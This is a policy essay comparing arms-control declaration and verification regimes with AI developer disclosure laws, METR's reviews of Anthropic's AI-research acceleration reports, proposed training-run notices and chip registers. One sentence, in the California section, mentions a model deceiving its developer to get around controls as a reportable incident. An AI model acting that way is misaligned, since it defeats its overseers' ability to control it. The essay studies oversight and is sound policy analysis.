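The American pharmaceutical industry objected to part of the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Its trade association said it supported the ban on biological weapons and could accept limited investigations of specific allegations, but it opposed routine visits to plants that nobody suspected of violations. When the United States rejected the draft in 2001, it cited the risk to confidential business information as one of its reasons.

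The companies' concern about secrets had some basis. An inspector at a chemical plant can learn a lot by measuring quantities, without knowing the temperature at which a reaction runs. Quantities are much less informative in biology, because a small stock of microbes can grow into a large one in days. An inspector who looked closely enough to learn anything useful might therefore see a strain or a production method that took years to develop, and a stolen sample of the strain might be enough to copy it.

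Drug companies also had less to gain than chemical companies. Their reputation rested on curing people, and news of germ-weapons inspections could only hurt it. The chemical industry stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out of the chemical treaty, but drug companies faced no comparable loss if it stayed out of the protocol. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024) quotes a comparison of the two systems by Jonathan Tucker, who wanted the protocol to copy the chemical treaty's rewards for members and penalties for non-members.

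Donald Mahley, the American negotiator who announced the rejection, later put much of the blame on his own government. In 2010 he wrote that the protocol had never been a priority for senior American officials. By his account, agencies identified problems with other countries' proposals, many of them adapted from the chemical treaty, but nobody tried to design something better. His account is plausible, partly because it makes the American objections look less carefully considered than they did in 2001, though he had some reason to spread the blame for a failure in which he played a leading part. Dando and Whitby, who worked on a British academic project that supported the protocol, conclude that the American government never seriously studied the alternatives.

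Secrecy alone doesn't seem to explain the drug companies' objections. They already let their own regulators look closely at how they make medicines, and some of their plants fall under the chemical treaty because they make enough organic chemicals. The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections by August 2025 without any public scandal over stolen secrets, although a company might not notice a theft or want to talk about it. The drug companies were probably bothered by the combination of foreign inspectors, valuable secrets and no obvious benefit. The American government could have offered them a benefit, or run enough trials to find out how serious the other two problems were. A comparison of only two industries can't show which change would have mattered most.

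### How a company differs from a state

A company's declarations are in some ways more reliable than a state's, mainly because the company is subject to a government. A court can order it to hand over records and can punish managers who sign false statements, which nobody could do to the Soviet Union. The law can also set the penalty in advance, whereas a state that catches a rival lying has to decide afterwards whether to risk responding.

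The penalty has to be large enough, though. Suppose a false declaration would be worth $50 million to a company. Under the simple condition for honesty in the previous section, a fine of $1 million makes lying unprofitable only if the chance of detection is above 50/51, or about 98%. With a fine of $450 million, the chance only has to exceed 10%. A government may also hesitate to punish a company it depends on for jobs, taxes or weapons.

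Employees also make it riskier for a company to lie. Vladimir Pasechnik had to defect to reveal what Biopreparat was doing, but an engineer at a private company can resign and work for a competitor. Many countries protect employees who report lawbreaking to the authorities. Their reports are especially useful for checking whether a declaration is complete, because an employee may know about a building that the company left off its list. This works much better if the law requires the company to declare the building, since otherwise the employee has no violation to report. Confidentiality agreements, company shares and fear for their careers still keep many people quiet, and a company can limit a secret to a few employees.

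The United States could compare a Russian inventory with its own satellite images, but an AI company has no comparable way to look inside a competitor. It can test the competitor's products, read its publications and hire its staff, but these reveal more about finished products than about work in progress. Someone other than a competitor therefore has to do most of the checking.

Competition law makes it even harder for companies to copy START, because it often tries to preserve the uncertainty between rivals that arms control tries to reduce. In the 1970s, tractor manufacturers in Britain began exchanging detailed figures on each other's sales. The European Commission banned the exchange in 1992, and the EU's highest court upheld the ban in 1998, even though the companies had not been sharing prices. A few manufacturers held most of the market, and the Commission reasoned that they would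 compete less if each could see exactly what the others were doing.

The law allows some sharing. Old or aggregated figures are usually safer to share than recent figures for individual companies, and an exchange about safety hazards is easier to defend than one about production plans. But companies that wanted to exchange full inventories would probably have to go through a regulator or another neutral body.

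This would protect their secrets, but it would also remove much of the reassurance. Under START, the rival itself read the inventory. If a company hurries because it overestimates a competitor's progress, the competitor's confidential report to a regulator won't slow the company down unless the regulator can tell it something about that progress. The CWC avoids this difficulty because governments are the ones that want to know whether an ink manufacturer is making mustard gas, and other ink manufacturers have no need to know.

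Publishing the declarations would solve that problem but create others. The law generally protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that publishes one usually loses the protection for good. Investors also read what a company publishes, and in the United States they can sue if it misleads them about something important. This discourages lies, but it also encourages lawyers to write vague statements and gives managers a reason to keep quiet about an accident that would lower the share price. A company trying to raise money may also exaggerate what its products can do. Investors therefore make some published claims more reliable, especially those that outsiders can later test, but may make voluntary reports of problems less complete.

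Unlike states, companies can also shift work to a subsidiary abroad, perhaps in a country whose law requires less, or sell a plant and leave the new owner to explain the old declarations. The chemical treaty limits this by attaching the declaration to the plant instead of the company, so the duty to declare remains when the owner changes. A new site in one of the countries without an adequate law may still go unnoticed.

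Finally, having a government oversee a company's declarations helps only if that government wants them to be accurate. British officials have no reason to help an ink manufacturer hide 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol. But a government with a secret weapons program could order a company to omit the chemical from its declaration, and the national authority would then send the false declaration to The Hague. National law can make companies report honestly to their own government, but other governments still need a way to check what that government passes on.

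## What AI developers disclose today and how far it can be trusted

Laws in the European Union and California now require frontier developers to report on their models, and a similar law in New York is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Some of the duties closely resemble arms-control notifications. The main difference is that developers report to regulators and the public, whereas under the 1988 agreement and START each side reported to its rival. Much of what outsiders know about AI companies still comes from the companies' voluntary reports.

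### The American order of 2023

President Biden created the first large reporting requirement for AI developers by executive order on October 30, 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company had to report to the Commerce Department if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It had to describe the training, say who held the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) and how it protected them, and share its safety test results.

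The order also came close to requiring an inventory. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where each one was and how much computing power it had. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster with that capacity would need 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to carry out 10^26 operations. The government would therefore have known which sites could do a reportable training run, even if nobody had declared one there. This might have helped it check whether the training reports were complete.

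In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would include plans for the next six months. It never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. A president can revoke an executive order without notice, whereas a party to the 1988 launch agreement must give a year's notice before leaving it.

### The European Union's notification rule

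The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so a notice may be due before training ends.

A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data and then by six. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Its developer would have to notify the Commission, but the American order would not have applied, because its threshold was ten times as high.

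Nobody outside the company can observe that number directly. Satellite images may show a data center and its cooling equipment, but they can't show whether the chips are training one large model or answering millions of customers. The notice is therefore much harder to check than a launch notice, although the two look similar.

After notifying the Commission, the developer has to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. A company that signs the code sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security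 breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Signing is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, EU law also provides a right to check what developers disclose. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

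The EU AI Act's biggest gap concerns models that never go on sale. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and probably also most purely internal use. A company could therefore use a powerful model for months to help build its successor before the AI Office receives a full report on the original model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarizing their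 risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

California's SB 53 partly fills the gap in the European rules. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they have given the office. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

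The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years, so a court could later compare the two versions. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

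New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature amended it in 2026, follows California's law closely but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

President Trump has tried to replace such state laws with a national policy. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override them. The order could not invalidate a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order.

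### What kind of declarations these are

| Duty | When it is due | Recipient | Kind of declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU: model above 10^25 operations** | Within two weeks | European Commission | Notice of an event |
| **EU code: report on a model's risks** | Normally by the model's release | AI Office | Report, which the Commission may check |
| **EU code: serious incident** | Within 2 to 15 days | AI Office | Notice of an event |
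| **California: report on a new model** | By the model's release | The public | Unchecked report |
| **California: risks from internal use** | Every three months, unless the developer sets another schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Unchecked report |
| **California: critical safety incident** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | Notice of an event |
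| **New York, from 2027: safety incident** | Within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Notice of an event |

None of these duties produces an inventory like START's. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but no developer has to regularly list all its models, chips and data centers. A regulator can check a report on one model against the company's records for that model, but has no running total that would reveal whether the company had left out another model.

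Disclosures in California are also not entirely unchecked. The state has no inspectors for AI companies, but its attorney general can investigate a suspected violation, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. The Soviet Union faced no comparable checks when it filed its biological returns. Still, someone has to suspect a violation first, and the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, may not have staff who can spot a weak argument about an AI model.

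A launch notice goes to officers who are already watching for missiles and will compare it with their radar within minutes. The best-informed readers of an AI developer's report would be its competitors, but they see only the published part, and competition law limits what they can tell each other directly. California keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries out of its public records. From 2027 the state's emergency office is due to publish a yearly summary without company names. This confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it leaves very few people able to notice an omission.

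The penalties also differ greatly. Suppose again that a lie is worth $50 million if it succeeds and nothing if the authorities detect it. California's maximum fine of $1 million would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 98%. For a developer with a yearly turnover of $40 billion, Europe's maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, which would deter the same lie if the chance of detection were above 4%. Public embarrassment, lawsuits and fines for several violations at once would strengthen deterrence in California, and the Commission may never impose its maximum. But on fines alone, a European declaration deserves much more trust than a Californian one.

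### How developers kept their voluntary promises

Before these laws, companies had promised to report voluntarily. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclosed about how their main models were built, what the models can do and how they are used. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about their training data, training compute and what happens after people start using the models.

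The two averages behind this fall aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers had changed many of the questions and scored a different group of companies. The index also measures whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true. A company could get full marks for a false figure, much as the Soviet Union got credit for taking part in the biological exchange.

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including a promise to publish reports on significant new models. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average company earned just over half of the available points, and OpenAI did best with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. A company that protects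 its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score badly, so a low score doesn't prove that the weights were unguarded.

Some disclosures have also been late. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published the safety document about three weeks later. Google regarded the release as experimental, but the public could already use the model. SB 53 now requires the report by the time of deployment, which leaves less room to justify a delay by calling a release experimental.

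Even a correct report may not show how safe a model is. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm. A company can therefore describe its safeguards accurately and still be wrong about whether they work, a problem that doesn't arise when a state accurately declares that a missile is in its silo.

### Anthropic's reports on its own speed

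The best-documented test of a developer's declarations concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover, among other things, how much AI is speeding up its research. If AI helps build better AI, models could improve faster than evaluators can test them. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed this part of the reports twice in 2026, and the second time it could compare the public version with internal data.

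METR's first review, which covered the February 2026 report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of AI, and METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published.

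In an August report, Anthropic declared that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

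The public sentence was hard to call false, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out that Anthropic's estimate was very close to the line and might be over it. In arms-control terms, the declaration was arguably correct but incomplete. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

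Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's own assessment, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing the data. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

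Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many tests. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than others.

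Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump with little other change in pace, but unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. An outsider who tracks only releases therefore has the same problem as an inspector who may visit only declared sites.

In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the computers to run it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but it was substantially uncertain about this too.

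Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. A skeptic could reply that if AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone raised the pace to only about 1.8 times the earlier rate, which is short of the threshold. The years METR used as a baseline may also have been slow ones for Anthropic, which would make the speedup look larger. The true number was close enough to the threshold that a modest error could change the verdict, as with the count of Russian warheads in 2024.

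Anthropic's statements to investors were less reassuring than its August report. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and according to Cotra it wrote in its securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Some of the change may reflect faster progress during the three months between the two documents. But investors can sue over a misleading filing, so the company had a strong reason to disclose a risk it already knew about.

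### Google's report and its chief's remarks

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. It found that AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

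The two statements can both be true. Suppose a laboratory's models used to improve by 10 points a year. The easy ideas have since run out, so its staff alone would now manage only 7 points, but AI adds 3. AI is then a major factor, responsible for 30% of the progress, but the pace has not accelerated. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to later work than the October report covered.

A less charitable reading is that a safety report finding no acceleration helps a company avoid further precautions, while an interview about self-improving AI makes it sound impressive. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right, because METR has not published a comparable assessment of Google. They also can't infer from the companies' reports that Anthropic is speeding up and Google is not, since each company judged its own progress by its own methods. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published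 on November 18, uses OpenAI's own version of the index that METR analyzed for Anthropic, along with counts of experiments and lines of code. Under START, both governments had to count missiles in the same way, and without that rule neither could have learned much from the other's totals.

### Why companies withhold the evidence

METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR was free to disclose which redactions mattered to its conclusions, and it did so in a table. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but must rely on METR's judgment about what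 it means.

Anthropic's two reasons for the redactions are that the information is commercially sensitive and that it could help other developers go faster. The second is partly about safety, because a company that worries about the pace of AI progress should not publish instructions for increasing it. Both reasons are plausible for details such as training methods, but they are harder to judge for the redactions as a whole, since the only outsiders who have seen the material can't describe it. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

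On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, wrote back on December 4, refusing to provide it or the omitted information. White broadly accepted METR's conclusions, called them serious and conceded that the redactions make it hard for others to verify the work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy may justify not publishing material, but does not rule out giving it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

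Byrne's distinction is sound, and the assessment supports it, because Anthropic had already trusted an outside group with the data for eleven weeks. The company could answer that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that a foreign legislature is harder to hold to an agreement than a small nonprofit. It might then have to say which reader it would accept. Chemical companies face much the same problem when international inspectors go through their records. However, the Chemical Weapons Convention settles in advance who may see what, while METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it.

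## What could transfer to AI: notices, inventories and shared observation

Several researchers want an agreement, usually between the United States and China, that would specify in advance what AI developers must disclose. Governments would make the agreement, and companies would supply most of the information.

The early proposals were modest. In a 2021 CNAS report on military AI, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre pointed out that outsiders can watch how a rival's autonomous ship behaves even though they can't inspect its programming. They therefore suggested rules of behavior for such systems and an exchange of information about where armed forces might deploy them. They also warned that confidence-building needs shared interests, which they thought the United States, China and Russia did not clearly have in cyberspace.

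In 2023 OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop on confidence-building measures for the AI models that companies build. The proceedings, by Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), list crisis hotlines, incident reports, published documentation of models, marks on AI-generated content, joint exercises, and shared data and tests. Companies or governments could carry these out. The list does not include advance notice of training or inventories. The participants also left open what counts as an incident, why anyone would report one, and how others could verify the report.

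*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists how past confidence-building measures could be used for AI as a research question. Other documents from that year borrow more directly from nuclear treaties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) briefly raises the idea of "a new START for AI", and a draft treaty published in November 2025 includes a register of chips with serial numbers.

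### A notice before training starts

Daley's test case is a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, meant to keep either side from being caught by surprise. Each country would have to declare any training run above a certain size before starting it, and let the other monitor the run. The agreement would set no upper limit on their size, so both countries could keep building larger models.

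The table drafts a notice for such an agreement, following the 1988 launch agreement where it can.

| Field | Example | Nearest item in a 1988 launch notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender** | The U.S. government, for Company A | The government that is launching |
| **Start** | January 1, 2027, valid for four days | Planned date, valid for four days |
| **Place** | Southeastern United States | Launch area, or a quadrant of an ocean |
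| **Size** | 10^27 operations | None |
| **Hardware** | 500,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second | None, since the sender need not name the type of missile |
| **Kind of run** | A new model, not further training of an old one | None, since the sender need not give a reason |
| **Safety tests** | What the developer will test for, and when | None |
| **Changes** | A new notice if the run grows or starts more than four days late | A new notice if the launch is more than four days late |

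The notice leaves out the finish date, but a reader can work it out. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a large run might get only 40% of their theoretical speed. Together, the chips would then carry out

500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^20 operations a second

and the run would take

10^27 ÷ (2 × 10^20) = 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days.

A run that started on January 1 would end around February 28. The rival wouldn't know the 40% figure, which depends on how good the company's engineers are. At 50% the run would end around February 16, and at 30% around March 19. The rival could therefore predict the finish to within about a month, or more closely if it had seen how long the company's earlier runs took.

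These numbers are realistic. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, 23 times a month. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, as outside estimates suggest, the site could carry out about 4.6 × 10^26 a month, compared with 5.2 × 10^26 for the imaginary site. Lee works for Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI projects. By mid-2026, the largest run Epoch AI knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, half the size of the example run.

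The finish date is worth keeping secret because a competitor could use it to time its own release, and a foreign intelligence service would know when there was a finished model to steal. The sender could hide the date by giving the number of chips only as a range. If the range were 100,000 to a million, the run could take anywhere from 29 to 289 days. But outsiders can often estimate how many chips a large data center holds, so the sender would also have to keep the location vague, as the 1988 agreement lets states do for submarines.

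Other proposals go much further. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require a report, including all the training code and data, before any training run above 10^22 operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. That limit is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, so the treaty would ban large models and require permits for small ones. The four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and think that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. They concede that there is no political will for their treaty today and suggest starting with transparency measures.

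### Why a training run is not like a launch

Unlike a missile launch, a training run has no visible flash or trajectory. A government that received no notice of a run would usually not know about it, so an unannounced run would probably alarm nobody.

Forecasters already rely on AI developers' disclosures. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* asks whether anyone will complete a training run of at least 10^27 operations before June 2027. The organizers will resolve the question using developers' statements about their own models, and will use Epoch AI's estimates only if the developers say nothing.

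A launch also has an obvious beginning, whereas a developer may stop a training run, change it, restart it from a saved copy, or train the finished model further a few months later. If the rule counted each stage separately, two stages of 6 × 10^26 operations would both fall under a threshold of 10^27, although together they exceed it. Scher and colleagues deal with this by defining a training run very broadly and setting a lower limit for further training of models that existed before the treaty. A notice would need similar definitions, which would probably cause more argument than the definition of a missile launch did.

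Finally, a notice of a training run reveals more than a notice of a missile launch. Russia already knows roughly how many missiles the United States has and what they can do, so it learns little about them from hearing that one will fly tomorrow. A rival that hears of a training run of 10^27 operations learns how ambitious the next model is. In this respect the notice is closer to announcing a new type of missile still in development, which the 1988 agreement never required.

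### Whether a notice would calm a race

Notices are meant to address the worry that developers hurry because they overestimate their rivals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies devices for checking what AI chips have done, makes the related point that developers will feel less pressure to break a norm if they can see others keeping to it.

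*Racing to the precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) supports the opposite view. It models several teams competing to build a very powerful AI first, and finds that the danger increases as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that discovers it is only slightly behind may be able to catch up by dropping some precautions, which gives the leader a reason to do the same.

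A small example suggests when each view is right. Company B can release its next model on day 90 after full testing, or on day 60 if it hurries. It thinks Company A is equally likely to release on day 50, day 75 or day 120. Hurrying changes who comes first only if A releases on day 75. Suppose being first is worth 12 to B. Without information about A's date, hurrying gives B an extra one-in-three chance of coming first, which is worth 4. If a notice lets B work out A's date, B will hurry only if A is releasing on day 75, but hurrying is then worth the full 12.

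| What hurrying costs B | Without a notice | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | B always hurries | B hurries one time in three |
| **6** | B never hurries | B hurries one time in three |
| **15** | B never hurries | B never hurries |

A notice therefore slows down a company that would otherwise rush anyway, but speeds up one that would otherwise take its time. If companies are already rushing blindly, as CNAS feared armed forces would, notices should help on balance. This probably describes AI developers today, who compete closely and know little about each other's schedules, but there is no direct evidence on how they would react to a rival's notice.

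The contents of the notice matter too. In the example, B reacts to A's date. If A also announced a month of safety tests, and B could believe it, B would have less reason to skip its own tests. Information about precautions therefore seems more likely than information about progress to reduce the pressure to race, although it is harder to check.

### Why a leader would agree

The lagging side clearly benefits from being warned, while the leader gives up some of the advantage of surprise. Daley thinks both could still want an exchange if they expect development to continue, if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if the burden of an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. If a large enough lead would be permanent, he argues, the leader has no reason to take part.

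The leader's decision can depend on small probabilities. Suppose that secrecy is worth 100 to the leader if its lead becomes permanent and nothing otherwise, and that exchanging notices is worth 5 because it prevents a panicked response by the rival. The leader should agree to exchange notices if it thinks the chance of a permanent lead is below 5%, and refuse if it thinks the chance is higher. Two officials in the same government could easily disagree about whether the chance is above 5%.

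Fear of sabotage might also persuade a leader to give notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a proposed form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that bids for sole dominance in AI. A leader that expected this would want to show that it was making no such bid. But notice of a very large run could equally convince a rival that the bid had begun, and would reveal how long the rival had to act.

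In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, McNamara (2024) suggests that a power other than the leader in AI go first. He borrows a Cold War idea in which one power takes a voluntary step and keeps pressing others to reciprocate. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to try this because it is behind in AI and cares less about military advantage. The EU could easily start announcing its very large training runs, but it has few of them, so the United States and China would learn little that they wanted to know.

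### A register of chips

Chips would be easier to inventory than models because they are physical objects that stay in one building for years. Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to list every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The list would include each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected, and serial numbers where they exist. Countries would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

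This closely follows START, which had unique identifiers, periodic inventories and notices of movement. The main difference is that START required most notices within five days after a missile moved, while the draft treaty requires them beforehand so that inspectors can watch.

Completeness is again the harder problem. The table shows how easily others could find an undeclared site, as judged by Scher and colleagues, and how long the site would need for runs of two sizes. An H100 can carry out about 10^15 operations a second, and the times are again based on 40% use of that capacity.

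| Chips at the site | Could others find it? | Time for 10^27 operations | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | Yes, it is hard to hide | 289 days | 3 days |
| **10,000** | Probably | 8 years | 29 days |
| **1,000** | Unclear | 79 years | 289 days |
| **100** | Perhaps only with great difficulty | 792 years | 8 years |

Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't economically worthwhile. To finish a run of 10^27 operations in that time, a single site would need more than 100,000 such chips, and others would probably notice it, so a register could be reasonably complete for runs of that size. It would be much less reliable for runs of 10^25 operations, the size at which European law requires a notice, because a site with 1,000 chips could finish one in a little over nine months. Several smaller sites might also share a run, which is becoming easier.

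The chip trade provides another way to look for omissions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Under START, each missile's record likewise began at the factory gate.

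An auditor could then compare production with the register, much as inspectors balanced South Africa's uranium records. If factories had shipped a million chips to a country, the register listed 930,000 and inspectors had certified the destruction of 40,000, 30,000 would be missing. That is only 3% of the shipment, but those chips could carry out 10^25 operations in about ten days, though 10^27 would take them more than two and a half years. The auditor would therefore need to judge the gap by the number of missing chips rather than their share of the total.

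The comparison would work best for chips made after the agreement began. A register that started late would miss earlier chips, like a missile inventory that left out everything built before the treaty. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, that governments may stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect, and that armed forces may refuse to list theirs. China also has a growing chip industry, so its rivals would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

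### Watching data centers from outside

Large data centers are easier to observe than most things in AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database of them based on open sources. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts find sites through news reports and satellite images, study the images with building permits and company statements, and then use models to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost.

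Published estimates already give rivals some information about each other. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. An American official who feared that China had secretly caught up might find this reassuring, at least about that site, while a Chinese official might conclude that China needs to build faster.

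Public coverage of data centers is uneven. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch AI's database covers sites in the United States, and that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain how to analyze the images. American permits and company statements are much easier to obtain than Chinese ones. The United States might therefore learn more from a mutual exchange than it gave away, as President Bush expected from Open Skies. Barnett proposes that governments share the locations of data centers and updates on what their AI systems can do.

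Under Open Skies, Russia could inspect a Norwegian camera and keep a copy of the film, whereas Huawei has no role in Epoch AI's public estimates and can reject them. A closer equivalent to Open Skies images would be readings from an electricity meter that both sides had examined before installation, sent to both at the same time. The host could then dispute what a reading meant, but not whether it was genuine.

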